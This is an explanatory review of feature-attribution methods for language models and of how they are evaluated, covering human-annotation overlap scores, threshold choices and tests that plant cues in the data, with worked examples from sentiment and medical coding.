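# Feature-attribution explanations with and without references: how they are evaluated, what references cost, and whether unsupervised methods keep up

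## What is a feature attribution, and where can a reference enter?

A feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. For language models, the parts are usually tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and software commonly displays the scores as a heat map over the text. People use attributions to check a model's work. For example, a clerk reviewing a suggested billing code wants to see which phrases in the patient's record led to it.

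Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute the scores and a fair number of ways to judge them. Some of these need a reference, a correct answer from outside the model. A reference annotation marks the parts of the input that count as the correct explanation. People usually make these annotations, but they can also come from another model or from how the data was designed. A reference output is the correct label or answer for the input.

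### Scores for one sentence

A sentiment classifier returns the probability that a review is favourable. For the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", it might return 0.92 (all numbers for this sentence are invented). An attribution might then give "superb" a score of 0.52, "but" 0.12, "thin" −0.05 and the other words scores near zero. The negative score means that "thin" lowered the probability.

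*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as a function $f$ from $d$ input features to one number, and an attribution method as a function $\phi$ that takes $f$ and an input $X$ and returns $d$ scores, one per feature. Most models return many numbers. A classifier gives a probability for each class, and a language model gives one for every possible next token, so someone has to choose which number to explain before computing the scores. *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) calls the chosen number the explanation target. Its first example is the probability of the class the model predicts.

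The standard methods derive their scores from the model alone, which makes them unsupervised explanation methods. A supervised explanation method, by contrast, trains the model or the explainer on reference annotations. (Lin and colleagues use "unsupervised" for models that learned without labels, which is a separate matter: an unsupervised explanation method can perfectly well explain a classifier that learned from labels.)

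Occlusion is the simplest. It removes one token, or swaps it for a neutral one, and takes the fall in the output as that token's score:

$$\phi_i = f(X) - f(X \text{ without } i)$$

If deleting "superb" lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.40, the word's score is 0.52. Occlusion's weakness is that it tests tokens one at a time. In "superb film, superb cast", deleting either "superb" leaves the other in place, so the probability hardly changes and both words score about zero.

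Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, deal with this. Start from a blank input, add the tokens one by one in some order, and credit each with the change in output when it enters; the Shapley value is a token's average credit over all orders. Say the blank input gives 0.5 and either "superb" alone, or both together, give 0.9. Whichever enters first earns 0.4 and the other earns nothing, so each ends up with 0.2. In symbols, with $D$ the set of all tokens and $X_S$ the input with only the tokens in $S$ present,

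$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[f(X_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(X_S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every subset of the other tokens. Nine words give 512 subsets to evaluate, and each additional word doubles that number, so practical implementations sample orderings of the words instead.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) masks random sets of tokens, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which tokens were present. The regression weights are the scores. KernelSHAP, a variant, sets up the sampling and the regression so that the weights approximate Shapley values. Both methods are slow on long texts. *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) reports that explaining one hospital discharge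 summary with these two methods took around 45 minutes on an A100 graphics processor.

Gradient methods avoid most of that computation. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when a token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model, moves slightly. Input times gradient multiplies the embedding by this gradient. Edin and colleagues then use the length of the resulting vector as the score, which discards the sign, so "thin" and "superb" would both get positive scores.

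A gradient describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Integrated gradients therefore averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $B$, often a blank one, to the real input:

$$\phi_i = (X_i - B_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(B + \alpha(X-B)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(X) - f(B)$. Many papers call $B$ the "reference" input, but it is only a starting point for comparison and carries no information about the correct answer or explanation.

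Attention weights are readily available in most current language models, which build the representation at each position as a weighted mixture of the representations at other positions. The simplest attention method uses these weights, usually from the last layer, as scores. But by the last layer, the vector at the position of "superb" already contains information from the rest of the sentence. Edin and colleagues point out that it may represent any token in the document, or several.

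These methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline input or what it means for a token to be "absent". Which heat-map a user should believe depends on what it is for.

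### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that earlier work often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output. A recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), still treats these as the two usual criteria.

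An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. A second classifier might also return 0.92 for the sentence about the thin plot, but only because of the word "but", which appeared mostly in favourable reviews during training. A heat-map that highlights "superb" would then be plausible and unfaithful, while one that highlights "but" would be faithful, though most readers would take it for a bug. Annotators see only the text, not the model, so they would mark "superb" for both classifiers.

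Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more worrying case, an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users judge the model's outputs better with this system than without it, because the plausible-looking heat-maps accompany the correct answers, but none of the heat-maps reflects how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when explanations have legal weight, such as when a judge reads one alongside a prediction of reoffending.

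The two qualities also diverge in real measurements. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label (a marked stretch is an evidence span, or rationale). On the movie reviews, they compared attention weights with LIME for the same classifier. Attention agreed better with the human marks, scoring 0.417, while LIME's 0.280 was barely above the 0.259 for a random ordering of tokens. But LIME was better at finding words the classifier depended on. Deleting the top-ranked tokens lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 0.187 for LIME, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for the random ordering. On the fact-checking dataset, however, LIME came first on both measures.

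Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers usually compare the highlights with human ones or ask people directly. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so tests of faithfulness rely on proxies such as the deletion test above. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating these tests an open problem. The proxies can also disagree, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines several that rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

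### Four places for a reference

Anyone who builds and tests an attribution method must decide how to train the model or the explainer, which output to explain, how many tokens to highlight, and how to score the result. A reference can enter into each of these decisions, and a method that uses none in training may still depend on one later.

In training, the annotations can shape either the model or a separate explainer. Edin and colleagues work on medical coding, in which a model assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital records. They train one of their models with a method from Cheng and colleagues, which adds to the usual penalty for wrong codes a penalty for attention weights that diverge from the evidence spans annotators marked. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) instead trains a separate explainer, ExpNet. This tiny network takes 24 attention values for each token from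 a frozen classifier and estimates the probability that a person would mark that token as important. The annotations came from people for a hate-speech dataset and from a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for movie reviews and grammaticality judgements.

A feature attribution can explain either the output that the model produced or the one it should have produced. DeYoung and colleagues explain the class that the model predicted, which requires no reference. The software of Miglani and colleagues explains the model's most likely text by default, or any target text that the user supplies. Edin and colleagues also examined explanations for codes that annotators had assigned and the model had missed, which they could identify only by using the annotators' list of codes. Mihaila uses the reference output to select inputs, training and testing ExpNet only on those that the classifier got right.

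The cut-off is easy to overlook. An attribution is a list of numbers, while a human annotation is a set of highlighted words, so before comparing them somebody has to decide where highlighting stops. With the scores above, a limit of one token highlights "superb" and a limit of two adds "but". Mihaila sets the limit for the methods he compares with ExpNet to the average number of words that the annotations mark in each dataset: 3 for movie reviews, 9 for hate speech, 15 for grammaticality. Edin and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the best match with annotations on a validation set. Even the deletion test can pick up a reference in this way, because one version in *ERASER* removes as many tokens as people marked on average. (The movie-review figures above come from another version, which removes fixed percentages of the text and averages the results.)

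Mihaila's grammaticality results show how much this can matter. The baselines for ExpNet include twelve established methods and a random marker that highlights tokens at the rate found in the annotations. All twelve methods scored between 0.323 and 0.356 for overlap with the human marks, below the random marker's 0.387. On a measure of ranking that needs no cut-off, however, some of the gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet, which was itself well above chance. Their rankings were evidently fine, so their low overlap scores probably came from the cut-off or some other step between scores and highlights.

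The last place a reference can enter is the scoring, where the dispute is sharpest. A test can measure how well an explanation overlaps with human annotations, or it can alter the input and measure how the model's output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should use neither human judgements nor correct labels, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and because a good method must be able to explain mistakes too. Mihaila disagrees. He argues that deleting words produces broken sentences unlike anything in the training data, and that a model may compensate for a missing word through other pathways, so agreement with people is the more principled standard where people have to rely on the explanation. These are serious objections to deletion, but they do not make human annotations evidence about the model. The annotations are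 identical for the two classifiers above, so they can't distinguish between them. Mihaila himself describes ExpNet's outputs as explanations aligned with how annotators reason, rather than as ground truth.

### Unsupervised methods under supervised tests

Training and scoring are independent choices, which gives four combinations.

| | Scoring needs reference annotations | Scoring uses only the model |
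|---|---|---|
| **Method needs reference annotations** | ExpNet, by overlap with human marks (Mihaila) | Attention weights of a coding model trained on evidence spans, by masking tokens (Edin and colleagues) |
| **Method uses only the model** | Attention, gradients and LIME, by agreement with human marks (DeYoung and colleagues) | The same three methods, by deleting tokens (DeYoung and colleagues) |

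Edin and colleagues cover all four cells in a single study by putting supervised and unsupervised methods through both kinds of test. The lower left cell deserves attention because researchers often call a method unsupervised when it was not trained on annotations, then judge it by how well it reproduces annotations. For example, Mihaila compares ExpNet, which was trained on annotated text from tasks other than the one under test, with twelve established methods that were not trained on annotations, and the headline score rewards agreement with annotations.

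*Why do you think that?* (2020) offers a cleaner comparison, with the same model trained both ways. On the fact-checking data from *ERASER*, its single-sentence model scored about 90 out of 100 on the labels whether or not it had learned from marked evidence. Its overlap with the human evidence was 85.1 with that training and 73.7 without. The unsupervised version may have picked worse evidence, or it may have picked usable evidence that nobody had marked. An overlap score does not distinguish between the two. Edin and colleagues describe the second case in their own data. When a hospital record mentions hypertension several times, the annotators may have marked only the first mention, so an attribution that correctly points to a later one gets a lower score.

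## How is an explanation scored against human annotations?

An overlap score compares the tokens people marked as evidence for a label with the tokens whose attribution scores pass a cut-off. The result depends heavily on how people mark the evidence, where the cut-off is set, and which formula compares the two sets. Changing the cut-off or the formula can reverse the ranking of two explanations of the same output.

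### From marks to a number

Annotators read a text with its label and mark the words that justify the label. When several people mark the same text, researchers have to merge their marks. A majority vote keeps the tokens that most annotators chose, and a union keeps every token that anyone chose. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both on hate-speech data, where annotators often pick different words. People mark whole words but models read pieces of words, so Mihaila gives every piece of a marked word the same mark. $G$ denotes the resulting set of reference tokens.

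The attribution has to become a set too. One option is to highlight every token whose score exceeds a threshold, and the other is to highlight the $K$ tokens with the highest scores. With $H$ for the highlighted set, the basic measures are

$$P = \frac{|H \cap G|}{|H|}, \qquad R = \frac{|H \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad \text{IOU} = \frac{|H \cap G|}{|H \cup G|}$$

Precision ($P$) is the share of the highlighted tokens ($H$) that the annotators also marked, and recall ($R$) is the share of the marked tokens that the explanation highlighted. F1 combines them and is high only when both are high. Intersection over union (IOU) divides the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either set. On a single text, IOU and F1 always rank explanations in the same order, because $F_1 = 2\,\text{IOU}/(1+\text{IOU})$. Precision at $K$ and recall at $K$ are the same ratios as $P$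 and $R$, with $H$ fixed to the top $K$ tokens.

These formulas ignore whether the tokens form phrases, so DeYoung and colleagues also apply IOU to spans. A highlighted span counts as a match if its IOU with some annotated span exceeds 0.5, and they calculate an F1 score from the matches. They thought requiring exact matches would be too harsh, because one extra word prevents a match but usually doesn't change the meaning.

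Edin and colleagues add measures that suit long documents with scattered evidence. Let $S$ be the annotated spans and $S^{+}$ those that contain at least one highlighted token. Then

$$\text{span recall} = \frac{|S^{+}|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{cover} = \frac{\sum_{s \in S^{+}} |s \cap H|}{\sum_{s \in S^{+}} |s|}$$

Span recall measures how many pieces of evidence the explanation highlighted at least partly, and cover measures how completely it highlighted those pieces. Another reported measure, the rate of empty explanations, is the fraction of cases in which no token reaches the threshold and the user sees no highlight.

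The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) needs no cut-off. It comes from lowering the threshold step by step, from the highest score to the lowest, and recording precision and recall each time. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compute it as average precision,

$$\text{AP} = \sum_i (R_i - R_{i-1})\,P_i$$

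where $P_i$ and $R_i$ are the precision and recall at the $i$-th threshold. Only steps that bring in a marked token raise recall, so AP is simply the average of the precision values at those steps.

### Two explanations of one sentence

Suppose a model assigns the billing code for a history of nicotine dependence to the note "Former smoker, lives alone, walks daily, quit smoking in 2010". The annotators mark "Former smoker" and "quit smoking". Two attribution methods, A and B, return these invented scores:

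| | Former | smoker | lives | alone | walks | daily | quit | smoking | in | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | marked | marked | | | | | marked | marked | | |
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.5, A highlights "Former smoker" and B highlights "smoker", "daily", "smoking" and "2010".

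| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| IOU | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Span-level F1 (IOU above 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Span recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Cover | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Recall at 5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Average precision | 0.68 | 0.82 |

A scores higher on F1, IOU and cover because it highlights all of one mention and nothing else. B scores higher on span recall because it highlights words in both mentions. B also has the higher average precision, because A ranks the words of the second mention last. A ranks the marked tokens 1, 2, 9 and 10, which gives $(1 + 1 + 3/9 + 4/10)/4 = 0.68$. B ranks them 1, 2, 5 and 6, which gives $(1 + 1 + 3/5 + 4/6)/4 = 0.82$.

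B scores zero on span-level F1 only because a match requires an overlap of more than half, and its "smoker" covers exactly half of "Former smoker". *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) uses a less strict version, which averages the best IOU for every span instead of counting matches. Under that version, B scores 0.33 and A still scores 0.67.

Published results contain similar reversals. Muscato and colleagues trained a hate-speech classifier in two stages, first to predict hidden annotations and then to label posts. With majority-vote annotations, it had a span-level F1 of 0.141 and an AUPRC of 0.745. With the union of all annotators' marks, its F1 rose to 0.495 and its AUPRC fell to 0.239. Which set of annotations gave the better result therefore depends on the measure reported.

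### ERASER

People were marking evidence in texts well before anyone used the marks to evaluate neural networks. DeYoung and colleagues trace the practice to Zaidan and colleagues, who in 2007 tried to improve text classifiers by training them on reviews in which annotators had marked the supporting passages. Later researchers compared explanations with human marks, but they used different datasets and measures, so nobody could tell whether the methods were improving.

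*ERASER*, published at the main computational linguistics conference in 2020, put seven existing datasets into one format and proposed one set of measures for them. DeYoung and colleagues modelled it on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks that had given the field a common way to compare models. The texts range from pairs of short sentences, averaging 16 tokens, to full articles about clinical trials, averaging 4,761. The other five datasets fall between these in length and cover movie reviews, claims to check against sources, commonsense questions, and two sets of questions about longer passages.

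The original annotators did not always mark all the evidence. In a negative movie review, for example, they might have marked only enough complaints to justify the label, which makes recall hard to interpret. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected exhaustive annotations for at least part of the test data in three of the datasets, including the movie reviews.

*ERASER* presents its measures as provisional. Its test sets are public partly for that reason, and it prefers the term "results board" to "leaderboard". Its baseline results justify the caution. One baseline has a selector that picks words and a classifier that sees only those words. On the movie reviews, training the selector on human marks raised its span-level F1 from 0.012 to 0.124 but lowered its token-level F1 from 0.322 to 0.285. Even so, the *ERASER* measures became the standard. Muscato and colleagues still describe them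 as the usual basis for evaluating explanations of hate-speech classifiers, but criticise the overlap scores for their fixed thresholds and for missing synonyms.

### The cut-off is a use of references

In the worked example, A has the higher F1 at a threshold of 0.5. With the same attribution scores, highlighting each method's top two tokens gives both an F1 of 0.67, and highlighting the top four gives both 0.50. Highlighting the top six gives B 0.80 and A 0.40.

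Someone therefore has to choose the cut-off, and the usual methods require annotations. *MDACE* (2023), which introduced a set of hospital records with marked evidence for each billing code, picks the threshold that gives the best F1 on annotated development records. Edin and colleagues tune theirs on 60 annotated records, even for models trained without evidence spans. Mihaila's $K$, the average annotation length, requires less detail from annotators but is still calculated from their marks.

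*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* includes a score that sets $K$ for each text to the number of tokens the annotators marked in it. Precision and recall are then always equal. This also gives the explanation information that no user would have, namely how much evidence the text contains. The paper also reports an alternative that averages F1 over 19 cut-offs.

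A method that tunes only a threshold on 60 annotated records learns one number from them, far less than a model trained on evidence spans learns, so calling it supervised would be pedantic. But a new task with no annotations has no validation set for tuning the threshold, so users there should expect a somewhat lower F1 score than the one reported in a paper.

A shared $K$ can also distort comparisons. The established methods Mihaila tests highlight a fixed number of tokens in every text, while his trained explainer highlights every token it rates above 0.5, so only the trained explainer can highlight more tokens in some texts than in others. The fixed $K$ may be why the established methods scored so similarly on his grammaticality data. If many of the sentences were barely longer than the $K$ of 15 tokens, every established method would have highlighted nearly the whole sentence.

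Average precision avoids the problem, and so does recall at a fixed $K$, such as 5, provided $K$ was chosen without looking at the annotations. But a product has to highlight a particular set of words, and neither measure shows what a user would see.

### When the same fact appears twice

The annotators in the example could reasonably have stopped after "Former smoker", because it already justifies the code. A's F1 would then rise from 0.67 to 1.00, while B's would fall from 0.50 to 0.33. B's average precision would also fall, from 0.82 to 0.70, which would put it well below A's. A third explanation that highlighted only "quit smoking" would score zero on every overlap measure, even though it would point the clerk to a good reason for the code.

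*MDACE* includes position-independent measures, which compare strings instead of locations, so a second "hypertension" counts even if the annotators marked only the first. These measures only match identical wording, so they do not count "quit smoking" when the annotators marked "former smoker", or the abbreviation "HTN" when they marked "hypertension".

How often that matters depends on the code. Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, counted the phrases that annotators marked in the *MDACE* records. The 133 pieces of evidence for hypertension used only 8 different strings, while the 20 for a history of nicotine dependence used 19.

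To see what overlap scores miss, Beckh and colleagues sorted explanations from two coding models into exact matches, proximate matches, partial matches, no match and empty. A proximate match overlaps every annotated span and stays within ten tokens of it. They included this category because they assumed that a clerk often needs only to be guided to the right part of the page. The better model found at least one annotated token in roughly 80% of cases, though exact matches were far less common. Two of the researchers read the "no match" group by hand and found that the highlighted phrases had the same meaning as the annotated ones in 46% of cases for a model trained on evidence spans and 53% for one trained without them.

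Those percentages are rough. The two readers had basic medical knowledge and compared the phrases without their context, so they would have counted "hypertension" as correct even in a sentence about the patient's mother. But they were also strict, requiring a close equivalent for every word of the annotated phrase. Still, if about half of the apparent failures match the annotation in meaning, a token-overlap score substantially understates how often these explanations would be useful.

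An explanation can score badly because the annotation is flawed. In one record, the patient had smoked for seven years "in the distant past", and the annotators had marked only those four words. An explanation that highlighted "smoked" would have scored zero because the marked phrase does not mention smoking.

### Is agreement with people the right yardstick?

More careful annotation could fix many of these faults, but the reference would still contain no information about the model, which is the main objection. Suppose the coding model had learned to assign the smoking code whenever a note ended with a year. An accurate attribution would put "2010" at the top and score badly. A plain list of smoking-related words would score almost perfectly, even if the model's outputs were random.

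*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) raises the same objection to every measure that checks explanations against prior knowledge. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, cites a similar worry about images. An edge detector traces the outlines of objects without using the classifier, but people may mistake those outlines for an explanation of the classifier's output. The review also notes that the quality of a heat map depends on both the classifier and the attribution method. A low overlap score might therefore mean that the method is poor, or that the method is fine and the model relies on the wrong words.

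On the clinical-trial articles in *ERASER*, attention weights scored an AUPRC of 0.506 for overlap with the human annotations, against 0.014 for a random ordering. Yet deleting the tokens that attention ranked highest barely changed the model's confidence, which rose by 0.002. Gradient scores barely beat the random ordering on overlap, at 0.016, but deleting their top tokens lowered confidence by 0.046. These results are not conclusive, because the model was weak at this task and no deletion changed its output much. Still, an overlap score alone would have put attention far ahead, with no evidence that the model used the words attention highlighted.

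As a precaution, researchers often score explanations only where the model is right. An online evaluation guide from DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, describes the assumption behind such comparisons: a model that predicts accurately presumably uses the intended evidence. The guide passes on a recommendation to keep only predictions that are both correct and confident. This removes some bad cases, but a model can be correct and confident for a bad reason, like the classifier that called a review favourable because of the word "but".

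Mihaila, who prefers to judge explanations by their agreement with humans, also argues that removal tests are circular because there is no ground truth to validate them against. The argument has some merit, since LIME computes its scores by masking tokens, much as a deletion test does. LIME's top-ranked tokens caused the largest drop in confidence on six of the seven *ERASER* datasets, and part of that lead may come from this similarity. Sarpong and Commey add that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

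Scoring an explanation against human annotations avoids circularity only because the test leaves out the model. The overlap score reliably measures agreement with the annotations, but not what the model used, which removal tests measure unreliably. In practice, neither test can replace the other. Sun and colleagues found that methods that score interactions between parts of the input agreed better with human annotations than ordinary token scores did, but token scores were better at finding what changed the model's output when removed.

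Mihaila also argues that agreement with people matters most where people have to act on the explanation. This argument is more persuasive, at least for some uses. A clerk confirming a smoking code needs to find the sentence about smoking. If the sentence is there and the code is right, it matters little to the clerk whether the model relied on that sentence or on the year. The clerk is using the highlighter as a search tool, and overlap with marked evidence is a sensible way to grade a search tool if it allows for repeated and reworded facts. Overlap is still an indirect measure, and Mihaila lists studies of whether his explanations help users as future work.

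The argument fails when the model suggests a wrong code. Edin and colleagues warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may persuade a clerk to accept the code. Overlap scores can't detect this danger because annotators mark evidence only for codes that belong in the record, so an explanation for a wrong code has nothing to be compared with. Beckh and colleagues, for example, evaluate explanations for codes the model got right and codes it missed, but not for codes it wrongly suggested.

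## Can the correct explanation be planted in advance?

Researchers can build data in which a model has to rely on a cue they chose. Suppose they assign the smoking code to hospital notes at random and add a year to the end of every note that received it. Only the year then predicts the code. If a model trained on these notes assigns the code correctly, it must be using the year, and a faithful attribution should highlight the year.

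Unlike human marks, a cue planted in the data provides a reference annotation that describes the model, but only if the model depends on that cue. According to *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), many such tests on tabular data define the correct explanation without looking at the model, so it may not match what the model does.

### Forcing the model to use the cue

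Zhou, Booth and colleagues (*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, 2021) found this problem in an earlier test by Adebayo and colleagues, which used photos with one background for dogs and another for birds. The test counted the background as the correct explanation. But a model that Zhou and colleagues trained on the same photos was accurate when shown the animal alone, the background alone, or both. The test would therefore have penalised an attribution for highlighting the animal even if the model had used the animal.

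They solve this by weakening the original evidence before planting anything. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, so a model that ignores the planted cue can expect an accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is 50% when $r = 0.5$. They then alter the inputs according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every image in one class. With $r = 0.5$ and 200 test images, a model that ignored the watermark would have less than a 1 in $10^{43}$ chance of reaching 95% accuracy.

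The reference also has to allow for absence. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, a model can solve the task by checking only whether the top is empty. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every region that any of the alterations could have changed. With $F$ for that set of features, the measure is the share of the total attribution inside it:

$$\text{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\phi_i|}$$

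One study trained 100 image classifiers on pairs of similar bird species with random labels and one of five planted alterations, such as a blur or a watermark. About 70 of the classifiers passed 95% accuracy, which they could do only by relying on the alteration, so nearly all of the attribution should have fallen inside the altered region. None of the five attribution methods tested achieved this consistently. The best was SHAP, a family of methods that approximate Shapley values. It put an average of 69% of the attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would have put 40%. The methods also tended to do better when the evidence for a label was the presence of a watermark than when it was the absence of one.

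For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A recurrent network with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using these articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, with an average of 10.3% over eleven training runs. The network may have picked up each article's signal from a neighbouring word's vector, which would explain the result but wouldn't make the attention weights more useful as token scores.

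Zhou and colleagues also tested selector-and-classifier models like the baseline in *ERASER*. When every article indicated the label, the selectors found the articles almost perfectly. They then made the articles informative in only one half of each review and set those in the other half to a randomly chosen article. The selectors still picked almost nothing but articles, but they included some uninformative ones and missed some informative ones. The classifier did receive the highlighted words, but a user would wrongly conclude that all of them mattered.

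With $r$ above 0.5 the original evidence keeps some value, which is closer to real data, and a single correct share no longer exists. Shapley values still give a lower bound. Let $a(\cdot)$ be the model's accuracy with only the named features available, $M$ the planted features and $O$ the original ones. Then

$$v(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[a(M) - a(\varnothing) + a(M \cup O) - a(O)\bigr]$$

For a perfect model, $a(M)$ and $a(M \cup O)$ are both 1, $a(\varnothing)$ is 0.5, and $a(O)$ is at most $r$, so $v(M)$ is at least $(1.5 - r)/2$. The two Shapley values add up to 0.5, so the planted features should receive a share of at least $1.5 - r$, or 70% when $r = 0.8$. SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as it should, but its attribution to the other alterations showed no such trend.

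### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, wanted models that also did a normal job on normal text. They took two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and enlarged each by 20% with synthetic examples. A synthetic example is a text from the dataset with made-up tokens inserted and its label set by a rule about those tokens. They used three rules:

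- One token determines the label.
- One token determines the label, but only if a second, "context" token is also present.
- The order of two tokens determines the label.

The two-token rules imitate a real failure. Sentiment classifiers have learned to look for ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review. A "3" on its own doesn't show whether the review is positive or negative.

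Two checks establish that a model uses the planted tokens. On a test set made only of synthetic examples, the models scored 99.7% or higher, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label. Bastings and colleagues then measured precision at $K$, with $K$ set to the number of planted tokens. Their results for the longer film reviews compare BERT, an early transformer language model, with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word:

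| Model and method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
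| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Gradient length, which some researchers had dismissed because it cannot give negative scores, was the best method for BERT but a poor one for the LSTM on two-token rules. A test with a single planted token would have hidden its weakness on the LSTM, where all four methods found that token perfectly.

Small choices in the set-up mattered just as much. Precision fell to between 0.34 and 0.46 across all the datasets and rules when the components of BERT's gradient were averaged instead of its length being used. For integrated gradients, the table uses BERT's mask token as the baseline input. Replacing it with a zero vector lowers the 0.99 for a single token to 0.59, and replacing it with the padding token lowers it to 0.28.

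The two checks are weaker for the context rule. Every text in the synthetic test set contains the context token, so a model that used only the other token would also score 100%. Bastings and colleagues added single planted tokens to some of the original texts without changing the labels, which encouraged the models to use both tokens, but neither check measures whether they learned to. The LSTM's 0.50 could therefore partly reflect correct explanations of a model that relied mostly on one token. This is less likely for BERT, because gradient length could hardly have found both tokens so often if only one affected the output.

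Another check is to make the planted cue conflict with the other evidence. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) plants shortcuts in data that pairs images with text, and keeps only inputs whose prediction follows the shortcut despite contradictory evidence. This checks reliance on the shortcut for each input, whereas accuracy checks it only on average. Bastings and colleagues ran a related experiment with planted tokens that contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

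### Tests that leave the model alone

Planting a cue in the training data requires training a new model. Two newer tests plant the evidence in the input instead, so they work on existing models.

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) joins sentences from different classes into a "mosaic" and tests explanations of why the classifier would assign one of those classes. Sentences from that class should get positive scores, and the others negative scores. The TextFocus score is the proportion of total attribution, ignoring sign, that comes from words with the expected sign, after dividing each sentence's scores by its length. For example, suppose the mosaic contains "The acting is superb" and "The plot is thin", and the target is the favourable class. If "superb" gets 0.50, "acting" −0.02, "thin" −0.30, "plot" 0.06 and the other words zero (again, invented numbers), only "superb"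 and "thin" have the expected sign, so the score is 0.80/0.88, or 0.91.

On three datasets, integrated gradients averaged 0.918, 0.830 and 0.943, and LIME averaged 0.902, 0.852 and 0.845. Four other methods stayed near 0.5, the level expected by chance. As a check, Mariotti and colleagues applied integrated gradients to an untrained model, and the average dropped from 0.91 to 0.51.

The mosaic test assumes that a favourable review contains no complaints. If it does contain one, a method that correctly finds the complaint loses points. Mariotti and colleagues acknowledge this and use only sentences that the model classifies correctly, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. The test is also coarse, because any word in the right sentence counts. This may partly explain why integrated gradients did so well here on a smaller version of BERT, after trailing gradient length in the planted-word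 tests. *TextFocus* did not test gradient length. Its plain gradient method averages the gradient's components, which Bastings and colleagues had already found to work poorly.

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues test large language models by hiding a message in a long, irrelevant text. The message gives the password to an invented place, and a question at the end asks for it. If the model answers correctly, they calculate a hit ratio, the share of the attribution that falls on the system prompt, the message and the question. This ratio should be close to 100%, because the model only has to retrieve the password.

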